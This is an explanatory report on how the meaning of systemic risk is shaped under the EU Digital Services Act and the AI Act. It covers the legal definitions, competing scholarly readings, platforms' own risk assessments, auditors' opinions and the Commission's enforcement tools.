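# Who Shapes the Meaning of AI Systemic Risk under the EU Digital Services Act and AI Act

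## What the two laws call systemic risk, and what they leave open

Two European Union regulations, the *Digital Services Act* (DSA) of 2022 and the AI Act of 2024, require certain technology companies to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The DSA places this duty on designated services, such as TikTok and YouTube. These are online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU that the European Commission, the EU's executive, has put under the DSA's strictest tier of rules. The AI Act places the duty on model providers, the companies that develop general-purpose AI models and bring them to the EU market, but only for their most capable models. A general-purpose AI model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, can perform many different tasks, and developers can build it into many products.

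A designated service that neglects the duty risks a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. But neither law lists every systemic risk, so someone has to decide whether, for example, a video feed that keeps teenagers awake or a chatbot that invents facts about a candidate counts as one. The legislators settled part of this question in the wording of the laws and left the rest to whoever would carry them out.

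The term comes from finance. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, trace its use in policy from a 1990 report on banking to a 2010 EU regulation, which defines systemic risk as a disruption of the financial system that could seriously damage the internal market and the real economy. The DSA and the AI Act apply the term to elections, health and rights, where it is much less clear what the system is. Palumbo (2026), in *Charting systemic risk management as a regulatory paradigm in EU digital legislation*, sees two possibilities. A risk may be systemic because it comes from a large technical system, such as a platform, or because it threatens a system in society and not only the individuals it harms. Palumbo takes the laws to cover both, reasoning that legislators would hardly have needed a new category if origin in a system were enough.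 But no accepted theory explains how digital services endanger social systems, and Palumbo concedes that other readings remain plausible.

### Four areas in the DSA

The DSA has no definition of systemic risk. Article 34(1) obliges designated services to look for any such risk in the EU that arises from how the service is designed, how it functions (algorithms included) or how people use it. The assessment must cover four areas:

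- the dissemination of illegal content;
- negative effects on fundamental rights, of which the article names seven: human dignity, private and family life, data protection, freedom of expression and information, non-discrimination, the rights of the child and consumer protection;
- negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security;
- negative effects relating to gender-based violence, public health and minors, and serious harm to people's physical or mental well-being.

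These are a minimum, because the risks a company has to assess "include" them. Some are also much better defined in law than others. A lawyer can establish, at least in principle, whether a post is illegal, and there is a large body of case law on fundamental rights. But "civic discourse" has no legal definition, and people disagree about what good civic discourse would look like. Hacker and colleagues observe that the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law, give little guidance on it. They attribute this to lasting disagreement among member states about how far platforms should answer for political speech. According to Palumbo, earlier EU legislation had made companies assess risks to fundamental rights, but these two laws are the first to include values as undefined and politically contested as civic discourse or public security.

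Article 34(2) requires a company to examine, as possible causes of the risks, its recommender systems (the algorithms that choose what each user sees) and other algorithms, content moderation, terms and conditions and their enforcement, advertising systems, and handling of data. The company must also consider deliberate manipulation (for example, through fake accounts or bots), the rapid spread of illegal or rule-breaking content, and regional and linguistic differences. It must repeat the assessment at least once a year and before launching any function likely to have a critical impact on the risks.

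All this helps a company find out where a harm might come from, but it does not specify how much worse public debate must get to count as a "negative effect". Nor does it settle what to do when protecting one area harms another, as when a platform removes lawful opinion along with false health claims. Companies must consider severity and probability, but they first have to decide what counts as a harm.

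### The AI Act's definition, phrase by phrase

The AI Act does define systemic risk, in Article 3(65). The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended many other parts of the Act in July 2026 but did not change this definition. The definition is one sentence, and each phrase narrows or widens the concept.

The AI Act's definition begins by limiting systemic risk to risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models. The Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets the bar for these at the level of the best general-purpose models known at the time. The threshold therefore rises as the technology improves, and a model can drop out of the category when better ones appear, even if its use and dangers have not changed.

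The word "specific" is hard to interpret, and Hacker and colleagues distinguish three readings. If it refers to the kind of risk, very few risks qualify, because older models can also help with cyberattacks or disinformation campaigns. If it refers to the level of risk, a risk qualifies when the most advanced models make it significantly greater. Help with biological weapons could then count even if an older model already offered some, provided that a new model gives an attacker much more. Or the word may only require that the most advanced models have the capability in question, even if other models have it too. Ordinary text and image generation would then be enough, and far more risks would qualify.

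Hacker and colleagues prefer the widest reading but conclude that the reading about levels prevails. That reading fits the AI Act's general definition of risk as a combination of probability and severity. It also fits Recital 110, in which systemic risks grow with a model's capabilities. In its guidelines, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, also treats high-impact capabilities as something beyond generic text or image generation.

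The risk must also have "a significant impact on the Union market". On a commercial reading, this would exclude harm to dignity or democracy that caused no financial loss. Hacker and colleagues propose reading the market as a legal construction in which fundamental rights are a basic element, but they admit that the wording is not conclusive and would prefer to delete the phrase. Palumbo gives the phrase little weight. Both laws rest on Article 114 of the EU's founding treaty, which empowers the EU to remove obstacles to its internal market, and Palumbo infers that both probably protect the same interests. Hacker and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from the same article. They argue that the DSA's drafters also relied on it and saw no need for a market condition, so the condition in the AI Act looks like a real restriction.

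The impact may result from the models' "reach" or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to one of five interests: fundamental rights, public security, safety, public health and "society as a whole". The list is formally closed, but the last item is so broad that the list is almost open. Palumbo mentions unemployment and inequality as long-term consequences of AI that could fall under that item.

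Finally, the risk must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", which runs from the model provider through the firms that build products on the model to the people who use those products. For example, a bias in one popular model can appear in hiring, lending and content moderation at the same time. Separate criteria in the Act, including the amount of computing used in training, determine which models fall under the duty.

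### How far apart the two concepts are

The laws overlap most in the interests they protect. Public health, public security and fundamental rights appear in both. Elections and civic discourse appear by name only in Article 34 of the DSA, though they would fit under "society as a whole" in the AI Act. The laws differ most in the source of the risk. Under the DSA, the risk may come from a service's design, its functioning or its users' behaviour, however sophisticated the technology is. Under the AI Act, it has to come from advanced capabilities. A model with few customers can therefore pose a systemic risk, as Palumbo notes, while an old model with millions of users may not.

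The two laws also differ in scope, specifically in the direction that risk spreads. Hacker and colleagues describe the spread as horizontal in the DSA, from user to user, and vertical in the AI Act, from a model into the products that others build on it.

An AI-generated election deepfake illustrates the differences. Suppose a fabricated recording in which a party leader seems to discuss buying votes spreads on a large video platform a few days before a national vote. The case fits fairly easily into the DSA's risk categories because the recording bears on an election, probably on the leader's rights, and on illegal content if national law forbids it. The software used to make it is irrelevant. The company would have to examine whether its recommender system promoted the recording and whether fake accounts helped spread it. Article 35(1)(k) lists prominent marking of deepfakes among the measures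 the company can take.

The DSA does not specify when such recordings amount to a systemic risk. A steady supply across several elections probably does, but one clip that a few thousand people hear and a broadcaster exposes within the hour is unlikely to. Article 34 does not apply if the clip circulates only on platforms with fewer than 45 million users.

The AI Act's systemic risk rules apply to general-purpose models, so they don't cover a program that only clones voices. If a general-purpose model made the recording, whether it falls under the rules depends almost entirely on what "specific" means in the Act's definition of systemic risk. If the word refers to kinds of risk, forged recordings don't count, because older models can produce them. If it refers to levels of risk, they count only if the most advanced models make electoral forgery markedly more likely or more damaging, for example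 by producing thousands of versions for different groups of voters. If it is enough that the most advanced models have the capability, forged recordings count. Under any of these readings, the risk would also have to affect the Union market, which is an awkward way to describe harm to an election. Article 50 separately requires providers of generative AI systems to mark their output, whether or not there is any systemic risk.

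Hacker and colleagues regard this dependence on frontier capabilities, those of the most advanced models at a given time, as a conceptual error that makes the AI Act's definition of systemic risk narrower than the DSA's. Research on finance looked for systemic risk in the connections between institutions, whereas the AI Act locates it in the properties of a single component. As a counterexample, Hacker and colleagues cite sexual deepfakes, which image models well behind the frontier already produce. They accept limiting the legal duties to certain models to spare small firms or concentrate supervision, but argue that legislators should present that limit as a policy choice and keep it out of the definition of the risk.

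They then test both laws on three kinds of harm. Large-scale discrimination qualifies under the DSA, where Article 34 names non-discrimination. They think it also qualifies under the AI Act because, although the evidence on whether larger models are more biased is mixed, people use the most advanced models more widely and trust them more, so the same bias does more damage. Environmental harm qualifies under the DSA through its effects on health and rights, and under the AI Act through the disproportionate energy and water use of the largest models. Hallucinations, the false statements that language models produce with confidence, are harder to classify. Error rates fall as models improve, so it is difficult to call the risk specific to the best models, though at most one can argue that their errors are more persuasive.

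On these tests, the AI Act is narrower than the DSA in one of the three cases. In the other two it is as broad, but only because Hacker and colleagues interpret "specific" broadly. The DSA also has a gap, since it covers hallucinations only when a model is built into a designated service.

Palumbo doubts that the two notions differ much in practice and points to Recital 118 of the AI Act. When a model is part of a designated service, authorities are to presume that compliance with the DSA satisfies the corresponding AI Act duties, unless significant risks appear that the DSA does not cover. Recital 32 of the 2026 amendment similarly makes the DSA assessment the "first point of entry" for AI systems that are designated services or part of one, though the AI Office can still investigate afterwards. Legislators evidently expect considerable overlap, but both recitals concern AI inside platforms.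 For models outside platforms, Palumbo's case for similarity addresses the protected interests and the market condition but does little to weaken the restriction imposed by the word "specific", so Hacker and colleagues' objection still applies to them.

### Who holds which role

With so much open, a great deal depends on who applies the wording. The formal roles are these:

| | DSA | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
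| Assesses | Designated service, at least yearly (Article 34); independent auditors check its compliance (Article 37) | Model provider (Article 55) |
| Supervises | Commission, which alone enforces these duties (Article 56) | Commission, which alone enforces these duties (Article 88), through the AI Office |
| Advises | Board for Digital Services | Scientific panel |
| Judges | Court of Justice of the EU, on Commission decisions; national courts, in disputes that the Commission has not taken up | Court of Justice of the EU, on Commission decisions |

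The Commission chairs the Board for Digital Services, whose members are the Digital Services Coordinators, the national regulators in charge of the DSA. The Board publishes a yearly report on the most prominent and recurrent systemic risks. The AI Act's scientific panel consists of independent experts who advise the AI Office and can alert it to a model that poses systemic risk. Under both laws, the company makes the first assessment and the Commission can reject it, but the DSA involves more people between those two steps.

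### Whose idea of risk prevails

Formal powers do not determine whose understanding of a risk others adopt. Griffin (2025), in *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act*, argues that risks are socially constructed. On this view the harms can still be real, but identifying a risk requires first deciding what it would damage and how much that matters. These are value judgments on which people with different interests disagree.

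Griffin's main example is disinformation. Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA do not mention it, and the recitals mention it only as an illustration. Yet the Commission's first guidance on reducing risks dealt with Russian disinformation and electoral interference, and in February 2025 a code on disinformation became the first official code of conduct under the DSA. Griffin attributes the consensus that disinformation is a systemic risk to years of research and discussion among politicians, journalists, academics and campaigners. Scientists still disagree about how common disinformation is and whether it changes anyone's political views.

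Griffin writes, borrowing a phrase from earlier scholarship, that "some people have a greater capacity to define risk than others". This capacity grows with money, connections to other influential actors and the ability to produce and use expert knowledge, so definitions tend to suit those who already have power. Weaker actors can still go to court, the press or a sympathetic official. Griffin also borrows the accounting scholar Michael Power's distinction between primary risks, which an organisation is supposed to manage, and secondary risk, which the organisation itself faces if others find its management inadequate. A campaign group that shows how a moderation algorithm silences a minority can expose the company to a possible fine, which the company is more likely to act on than the harm to the public.

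Griffin sorts the participants into three groups: the regulated companies, public authorities and external stakeholders. Each group has internal divisions. Within a company, executives, lawyers, engineers and "trust and safety" staff want different things, and shareholders have their own interests. Public authorities include the Commission, the Digital Services Coordinators, the courts and the police. External stakeholders include auditors, consultants and software vendors as well as non-governmental organisations (NGOs), academics and the media, so they are not necessarily financially independent of the companies. Griffin bases this classification on existing scholarship and acquaintance with experts who work on the DSA, and offers the conclusions as hypotheses for others to test. Griffin designed the classification for the DSA, and the AI Act's scientific panel fits it less neatly because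 the panel is a body of outside experts with a legal power to issue alerts.

Other work on the two laws takes a functional view, treating risk management as a technical task that people do well or badly. For example, *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026) compares the Board's first yearly report with two rounds of company assessments to examine it against its stated aim of giving an overview of prominent and recurrent risks. The search by Hacker and colleagues for a sounder definition also fits this view.

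This approach is clearly useful for identifying work that is bad on any understanding of risk, such as a platform never checking how its recommender system behaves in one of the languages its users speak. It helps less where people disagree about the harm. A company could test whether its recommender system promotes posts that break the rules, or whether ranking by engagement makes political debate more hostile regardless of what the posts contain. Even if both studies were excellent, someone would still have to choose which one counts as the assessment of risks to civic discourse, and Griffin's approach is more useful for making that choice.

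Griffin's account includes three distinct kinds of influence. One comes from writing the first text, which companies do. Griffin calls this a "first-mover advantage" because whoever writes first picks the issues, the data and the measures of success, and everyone else has to respond to them. Under the AI Act, model providers share this advantage with the experts who drafted the Code of Practice, a voluntary 2025 code that already names four risks.

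Public authorities decide what is legally binding. The Commission can find that a company has broken the law, and the Court of Justice can overrule the Commission.

Agenda-setting is influence over which issues people treat as risks and how they frame them, but it carries no power to decide. Most NGOs, researchers and journalists have only this kind of influence. Companies also set the agenda through their assessments, and the Commission does so whenever it announces a request for information (a formal demand for documents or answers) and names the risk that prompted it.

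Influence of any kind means a change in the working meaning of systemic risk that would not have happened without the actor. This is hard to prove even when an NGO attends every consultation and its priority appears in the next guidelines, because the NGO may have caused the change or the Commission may have already planned it. It is particularly hard to tell whose involvement made a difference on disinformation, where so many people pushed in the same direction for years.

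## How platforms and their auditors write the first account of risk

Under the DSA, the first detailed description of a systemic risk usually comes from the company whose service may be causing it. Companies made their first yearly assessments in 2023, but the public saw none until the end of 2024. Then 19 of the 25 services designated at the time published theirs within two weeks, according to the DSA Observatory's *DSA risk assessment reports* (2024), a guide by University of Amsterdam researchers. A second batch followed in November 2025, and a third began to appear in late 2026.

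### One year's cycle

The social network X, formerly Twitter, has disclosed at least an outline of its method. The summary of its third assessment covers the twelve months to June 2025 (X, 2025). X considered new "inherent" risks, meaning risks before any safeguards, then listed its controls, estimated the "residual" risk that remained and named further steps it could explore.

A company first has to divide the four areas of Article 34 into risks that its staff can assess. The law prescribes no method, and Broughton Micova (2024), in *Evaluating systemic risk management under the DSA*, found that each company had made its own scheme. Amazon used four broad categories, while Google wrote 40 risk statements. TikTok split illegal content into child sexual abuse material, terrorist content and hate speech, but reduced public health to medical misinformation. That definition leaves no obvious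 place under public health for a feed that keeps teenagers awake. A company using it may deal with the feed under another heading or leave it out.

Platforms then score the risks. X treats inherent risk as a function of probability and severity, and sorts residual risks into three tiers, from critical or high down to low or negligible. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), an NGO in The Hague, reviewed assessments by Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube for its *Five Critical Lessons from Three Years of DSA Risk Assessments* (2026). ECNL found that X gives no thresholds for its tiers, so outsiders can't check why it put a risk in one tier rather than another. In 2025, TikTok gave a single residual risk score of "medium" for all fundamental rights, so readers can't tell whether it found moderate problems with every right or a grave problem with one and hardly any with the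 others.

Article 35 requires measures that are reasonable, proportionate and effective. The company chooses the measures and usually also the metric others use to judge them. TikTok, for instance, presents the amount of illegal content it removes before anyone complains as a sign that its moderation works. But that amount can rise either because detection has improved or because there is more illegal content to find. ECNL notes that TikTok estimates neither the total amount of illegal content nor how much of what it removed was lawful.

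X relies on an even narrower figure to claim roughly 99% accuracy. It reports that users appealed about 2% of the labels it uses to restrict posts' reach, and that it reversed 1% of the decisions they appealed. For 10,000 labelled posts, that means about 200 appeals and two reversals. The figure does not show whether the other 9,800 posts were labelled correctly, or whether X failed to label other harmful posts.

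In the first half of 2025, YouTube reversed 247,357 of the 483,750 moderation decisions that users complained about. TikTok restored about 1.3 million items after some 3 million complaints, while reporting that its automated moderation was over 98% accurate. ECNL reads a little too much into these figures when it infers a high error rate. People mostly appeal decisions they think are wrong, so appeals are not a representative sample. TikTok's 98% could be right even if every restored item was an automated mistake, provided its systems made at least 65 million decisions in those six months. ECNL's stronger criticism is that neither company discussed the discrepancy in its risk assessment.

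Under Article 37, an independent auditor then examines the company's compliance. If the auditor recommends changes, the company has to make them or explain in an "audit implementation report" why it will not. The company publishes the risk assessment, the audit and its response, but Article 42 allows it to remove confidential information from them. The published account is therefore shorter than the one the Commission receives, and it is several months old by the time outsiders read it.

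### Why going first matters

Others then build on what the companies have written. For its first yearly report, in late 2025, the Board for Digital Services drew on the companies' assessments, audits and transparency reports, along with independent research and NGO contributions, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Digital Services Act report lays out landscape of systemic risks online*. *From First to Second Iteration* (2026), by two NGOs, the Civil Liberties Union for Europe and the European Partnership for Democracy, argues that the Board ended up close to the platforms' own account, in which harm comes mainly from people who misuse a neutral service.

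This is what a first-mover advantage would look like, though the older consensus on disinformation may explain part of the resemblance.

Companies' first accounts of risk can shape even independent research. Broughton Micova thought the first reports were too thin for evaluating the companies' work, and expected them to be more useful for helping researchers decide which internal data to request. Researchers who use the reports this way start from the company's description of its risks and look for what it left out. *The DSA's Systemic Risk Framework*, Jóźwiak's account of a March 2025 workshop of researchers and civil society experts, reports a worry that early, narrow readings of systemic risk could become hard to change later. Participants also noticed that companies had put little effort into defining systemic risk, and that none had looked at how risks travel between platforms.

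A company can also revise its account each year. According to Digital Watch's *US platforms signal political shift in DSA risk reports*, LinkedIn's second published assessment no longer mentioned some earlier commitments on health misinformation and civic integrity. TikTok, by contrast, wrote more about hate speech, elections and fact-checking.

### Who decides inside the company

Griffin's *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act* uses research on corporate compliance to assess how much influence each group inside a company has. Senior executives make the final decisions, and chief executives at the leading platforms have an unusual amount of power. Shareholders rarely take part in risk decisions, but executives receive much of their pay in shares, so the two groups tend to want the same things. When several platforms laid off large numbers of moderators and trust-and-safety staff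 in 2023, their share prices rose.

The profit motive sometimes supports risk management. Spam, fraud and harassment drive away users and advertisers, so a company has a commercial reason to count them as risks. It has much less reason to count a feed that keeps people scrolling for too long.

Studies of privacy and data protection suggest that the work of legal staff drifts towards formal procedures that fit the company's business goals, even though the staff may care about the spirit of the law. Trust-and-safety staff write and enforce content rules, protect children and deal with abuse. Many of the measures listed in Article 35 are already part of their job, so they do much of the practical work on the assessment. They have become a profession, with associations, a journal and conferences where they meet academics and NGOs. Griffin expects this to strengthen their position inside the company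 and to help the company spread its understanding of risk outside.

A trust-and-safety team can write a new rule against health scams largely by itself. To stop the recommender system from promoting the posts that keep people scrolling, it needs engineers, who have many other demands on their time, to rebuild part of the product, and executives to accept a possible loss of revenue. This partly explains why companies' lists of safeguards contain many content rules and few design changes.

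Article 41 is meant to shift this balance by requiring each company to have a compliance function that is independent of its business operations. The head of that function reports directly to top management and cannot be dismissed without its prior approval. Top managers must also oversee and approve the strategy for handling risks. The aim is for someone inside the company to be able to warn an engineering team that its feature creates a legal risk, and to go to top management if the team ignores the warning.

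Griffin doubts that this will be enough and expects a lot of "cosmetic compliance", procedures that appear compliant but change little about how the business runs. Earlier research found it most often where rules are vague, guidance comes from many sources and the public cannot see a company's internal processes. The DSA fits this description closely. Griffin cites a study of technology companies in which privacy staff wrote policies that product teams treated as a formality.

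So far the audits show mainly that compliance functions exist. In its *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026), the accounting firm KPMG, which itself audits platforms under the DSA, compared 23 reports from the second published round. About nine in ten opinions on Article 41, which requires the compliance function, were positive, and all the negative ones concerned one platform. Auditors' remaining complaints mostly concerned missing approvals and poor evidence of the function's authority and reporting lines. Auditors can check whether the head of compliance signed a document much more easily than they can find out whether engineers ever changed a ranking system because that person objected.

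### What studies of the reports found

The studies agree that the first assessments differed greatly. *Doing Audits Right?* (2025) compared 19 first-round reports, looking particularly at whether companies had examined samples of actual content, and found large differences in depth, rigour and openness. Google had sampled widely but offered little insight into systemic risk. *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026) examined the reports of eight platforms and found that each used its own approach, except Facebook and Instagram, which both belong to Meta and shared one.

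Most companies looked for the source of risk outside themselves. Griffin cites commentators who noticed that, in the first reports, companies blamed "bad actors", such as people who run fake accounts, and said little about harm from their own business practices. The same commentators found that companies described at length moderation and safety measures they already had, and presented them as mitigation of systemic risk. Those measures may still work well, but the assessments can't have been the reason companies adopted them.

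A year later, Liberties and EPD checked whether this had changed. They reviewed the coverage of elections and civic discourse in the second published reports on seven services (Facebook, Instagram, Google Search, YouTube, LinkedIn, TikTok and X). They graded the companies from "very weak" to "very strong" on four benchmarks: whether they analysed the risks of their services' design, how broadly they understood civic discourse, whether outsiders could judge their safeguards, and how openly they described their internal organisation and consultations.

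Very little had changed. Meta, Google and LinkedIn got no grade above "limited", the middle of the scale, on any benchmark. Companies still treated civic discourse mainly as a matter of disinformation around elections, and hardly discussed subjects such as polarisation or the silencing of minorities by lawful but hostile posts. Meta's reports on Facebook and Instagram were almost identical, even though political influencers and young users matter much more on Instagram.

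The grades are the NGOs' own judgments, based on benchmarks they derived from Articles 34 and 35, and another reader could be more lenient. ECNL, which also applied its own recommendations, reached a similar conclusion on fundamental rights after three years of assessments, although it found that their structure had improved. By the third year, every company in its sample except YouTube had a separate section on fundamental rights. More of them also admitted that automated moderation can harm free expression, but none analysed that harm rigorously.

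The reports are weakest on recommender systems, although Article 34(2) names these first among the possible causes of risk. KGI's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act*, a brief from a Georgetown University research institute, found that the first assessments and audits largely neglected the role of platform design. In the second batch, Liberties and EPD found descriptions of recommender systems but hardly any measurements. No company disclosed, for example, how much its system amplified political posts or how diverse a range of views it showed people. LinkedIn did consider whether its design could make harm worse, and concluded that its professional character mostly prevents this. TikTok described its system more clearly than the other companies did and acknowledged that content can spread very fast, but disclosed no negative findings.

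People with access to internal material have also found gaps in the platforms' risk assessments, though some of the analysis missing from the public versions may exist in company files. KGI's *Measuring Risk I* compared Meta's and TikTok's assessments with internal documents that emerged in US lawsuits and found significant gaps between what the companies claimed publicly about their safeguards and how they actually handled the risks. Isola (2026) reports in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that the Commission preliminarily found in November 2026 that TikTok had inadequately assessed how its feed leads users into long runs of similar, harmful videos.

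Companies quickly began to cover generative AI in their reports. In *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, Scott and Jahangir (2026) searched the newest reports with an AI research tool and found that companies which had mostly called AI an emerging threat in 2025 now considered it across all kinds of harm. Google added the risk that people use AI while thinking about suicide or self-harm, and the risk of unhealthy relationships with chatbots. AliExpress reported that AI had made it harder to tell fake reviews from real ones. The tool matches exact words, so it is more useful for checking whether a company mentions a risk than for assessing how well the company analysed it.

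TikTok reported labelling 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in the year to March 2026, about 70% of them automatically. Scott and Jahangir could not establish whether this was all the synthetic video on the platform or only part of it. Without a total, neither this number nor TikTok's count of removals shows how much the company missed.

X is a special case because its users can make images with Grok, the chatbot built into the service. In its 2026 assessment, X acknowledged that AI features make "synthetic intimate imagery" cheaper to produce, but it wrote mostly about images that people make elsewhere and then post. X thus repeated the "bad actor" account, this time for a tool that it offers itself. The Commission is investigating, among other things, whether X assessed Grok's functions before adding them (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems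 under Digital Services Act*).

X's safeguards fit its account of the risk. According to *Grok Unleashed*, an investigation by AI Forensics, an NGO that studies algorithms, the safeguards include labels for manipulated media and a database of digital fingerprints of known abusive images. Fingerprints catch only copies of images already in the database, so for new images, such as those Grok has just produced, X has to rely on its general detection of content that breaks the rules.

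### What auditors check

Article 37 of the Digital Services Act makes the company pay for its yearly audit, and the company also chooses the auditor. To protect the auditor's independence, the law bars fees that depend on the result. It also bars the auditor from selling the company other services on the same subjects in the year before or after the audit.

For each duty, the auditor gives an opinion that is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", or declines to reach a conclusion. Auditors need criteria for these opinions, but Articles 34 and 35 offer few. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, read all 19 first-round audits and found that auditors mostly assessed procedure. They checked whether a company had documented its process and linked each risk to a measure.

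The auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search recommended clearer internal policies on when the likely "critical impact" of a new function requires an extra assessment. None of the auditors named a feature that should have triggered one, since that would have required deciding what counts as a "critical impact". The companies therefore largely set the standard that their auditors applied.

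One reason for this caution, according to Griffin, is that auditors may be liable if they make a substantive judgment about risk that turns out to be wrong. Earlier research also found that auditing pushes organisations towards standard procedures and things they can count. Three firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the first 19 audits, so their habits spread easily across the industry.

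In the second published round, auditors were still far less sure about systemic risk than about most other duties. These are the shares of each opinion that KPMG found:

| Duty | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assess the risks (Article 34(1)) | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Examine their possible causes (Article 34(2)) | 41% | 36% | 5% | 18% |
| Mitigate them (Article 35(1)) | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |

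Across all DSA duties, 79% of audit opinions were positive. Compliance with the duty to keep an assessment's supporting documents is easy to check, and 87% of opinions on it were positive. Auditors gave no negative opinions that year on the separate rules for recommender systems. But those rules are about explaining a system's main parameters and giving users options, so a company can satisfy them without studying how its system affects public debate or teenagers.

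Many of the missing conclusions follow from a policy of the European Contact Group, an industry coalition that includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG. The group often advises auditors not to give an opinion on a duty while the Commission is investigating the company's compliance with it, because the Commission may hold evidence the auditors have not seen. As a result, auditors often give no opinion where a company's risk management is most in doubt. Albert suspects that auditors also fear liability, and cites a legal scholar who doubts that the DSA permits such abstentions.

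When FTI Consulting audited X in 2024, it gave the only negative opinions on systemic risk in the first round of audits. It found that X had not properly assessed how its recommender systems, moderation, advertising and use of data affected its risks. X said it had a separate assessment of data-related risks but never produced it. X also left borderline posts online while showing them to fewer people, and counted this only as a safeguard. FTI objected that X should have considered that the posts might still do harm.

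X declined to carry out the recommendations. It argued that the law was uncertain and that the Commission, which was still investigating, might reach a different view from FTI's. For the next audit, X replaced FTI, which had been critical, with BDO, a member of the European Contact Group. BDO gave no opinion on the duties under investigation, as X could have predicted. The DSA allows companies to change auditors, and some other EU laws require it periodically, but only X and AliExpress did so among the first 19 services.

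Audits can change what companies do when the duty is precise. Broughton Micova reports that LinkedIn promised to improve its complaints procedure after auditors found it lacking, and that Meta added missing accuracy figures to its transparency reports. She concludes that audits could also change how companies handle systemic risk if regulators or others spelled out what they expect.

### Consultants and software suppliers

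Consultants and software firms, like auditors, earn money from the DSA. Consultants help companies prepare their assessments, and software firms sell tools that detect harmful content or measure how common it is. A tool that counts harassment must contain a definition of harassment, and every platform that buys the tool adopts some of that definition.

Griffin expects each supplier to describe risk in a way that creates demand for its product. A software firm benefits if systemic risk means bad content that a program can find and remove, while a consultant benefits if it means that the company must reorganise itself. Both depend on platforms as their main customers, so they have a reason to sympathise with platforms. Tremau, a consultancy whose executives include a former member of the Commission team that drafted the DSA, has argued that NGOs should give platforms "just a little bit of grace"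 because the assessments are difficult.

### The companies' reply

Tremau has a point about the difficulty. In May 2023, while the first assessments were under way, two organisations with platform members held a workshop for companies and outside experts. Participants included the companies behind 11 of the 17 platforms then designated and both search engines. Sullivan and Pielemeier (2023), in *Unpacking “Systemic Risk” Under the EU’s Digital Service Act*, report that participants could not agree whether "systemic" refers to a risk's source or its target, the ambiguity that Palumbo later described. Participants also asked whose law decides what content is illegal when member states disagree, and found that methods for measuring risks to elections and civic discourse were among the least developed.

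Guidance came slowly. The Commission published its guidelines on protecting minors in July 2025, about two years after the first assessments began. The Board's first report followed later that year and expressly offered no guidance on compliance. In September 2026, *Click, Branch, Audit* (2026) still described the method for turning these duties into an evaluation as under-specified. The companies' critics largely agree, and ECNL, Liberties and EPD all want the Commission to set clearer expectations. Some researchers at the workshop that Jóźwiak describes were more hesitant, because a precise definition adopted too early could exclude risks that nobody yet understands.

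There is also a good practical reason to ask companies for the first draft, since they have the data and their engineers know how the systems work. But that also makes their silence on recommender systems harder to excuse. Vague law may explain why a company doesn't know how much polarisation is too much, but not why it withholds what it has measured.

The guidelines on minors are a rough test of how much vagueness was to blame, and clearer expectations do seem to change what companies write down. Scott and Jahangir found that most companies compared their child protection with the guidelines in their 2026 reports, which they had not done the year before. Snapchat added two risks that the EU now expects companies to address: children under 13 getting onto the service, and criminals recruiting minors there.

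Platforms and their auditors don't settle every disagreement. Pornhub again refused to verify the age of all its visitors, arguing that this would drive people to less safe sites and endanger adults' privacy. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected the argument and rated the site non-compliant on the protection of minors. FTI had given it the same rating a year earlier.

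## How the Commission and national regulators revise that account

Under the DSA, a company's description of its own risks stands until someone with authority rejects it, and that is almost always the European Commission. The Commission can start with an informal letter and go as far as a fine. With each step in between, it also shows companies which harms they should treat as systemic risks.

### The Commission's tools, from softest to hardest

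| Tool | Effect on the company | What it signals about a risk |
|---|---|---|
| Informal letters and meetings | No legal duty | A subject that worries officials |
| Guidelines (Article 35(3)) | Not binding, but a company that departs from them may have to justify its own measures | Which harms the Commission takes seriously and which measures it prefers |
| Codes of conduct (Article 45) | Voluntary; auditors check whether signatories keep their commitments | Agreed measures and ways of counting results |
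| Request for information (Article 67) | A false or misleading answer can cost up to 1% of turnover | A subject the Commission may pursue |
| Formal proceedings (Article 66) | An investigation, with no finding yet | A suspected failure to assess or reduce a particular risk |
| Preliminary findings (Article 73) | The company may read the file and reply | Why the Commission thinks an assessment or safeguard is inadequate |
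| Binding commitments (Article 71) | The company must keep its promises | A change that the Commission accepts as sufficient |
| Non-compliance decision and fine (Articles 73 and 74) | The company must end the breach and may have to pay up to 6% of turnover | What the law requires, unless a court disagrees |

The Commission needs little evidence to use the softer tools, so it can quickly draw attention to a new subject. In March 2024 it sent requests for information about generative AI to eight services, including Bing, Google Search, TikTok and X. It asked how they dealt with hallucinations, viral deepfakes and automated manipulation that could mislead voters. Article 34 doesn't mention hallucinations, and a question from the Commission doesn't make them a systemic risk. But the companies had to explain in writing how they handled them, which made it awkward to leave the subject out of later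 assessments.

The Commission increasingly judges platforms against its guidelines on minors when it enforces the DSA, according to *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*, a review by Sarah K (2026) for the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. Those guidelines ask platforms to give children's accounts the highest privacy and safety settings by default, so a platform that leaves the settings to children or their parents now runs a legal risk.

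Binding commitments can change a product without settling what the law means. In April 2024 the Commission opened proceedings over TikTok Lite, a version of the app that rewarded people in France and Spain for watching videos. It suspected that TikTok had launched the rewards without first assessing how addictive they might be. TikTok suspended them within days, and in August the Commission accepted a legally binding commitment from the company to withdraw them permanently from the EU. The case ended in less than four months without a finding that TikTok had broken the law, so other companies could see what the Commission disliked but got no ruling on what Articles 34 and 35 require.

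### How disinformation became a risk to manage

The Commission made disinformation central mostly through non-binding measures. It began before the DSA, with a voluntary code that large platforms signed in 2018 and strengthened in 2022. Signatories promise, among other things, to stop disinformation from earning advertising money, act against fake accounts and work with fact-checkers.

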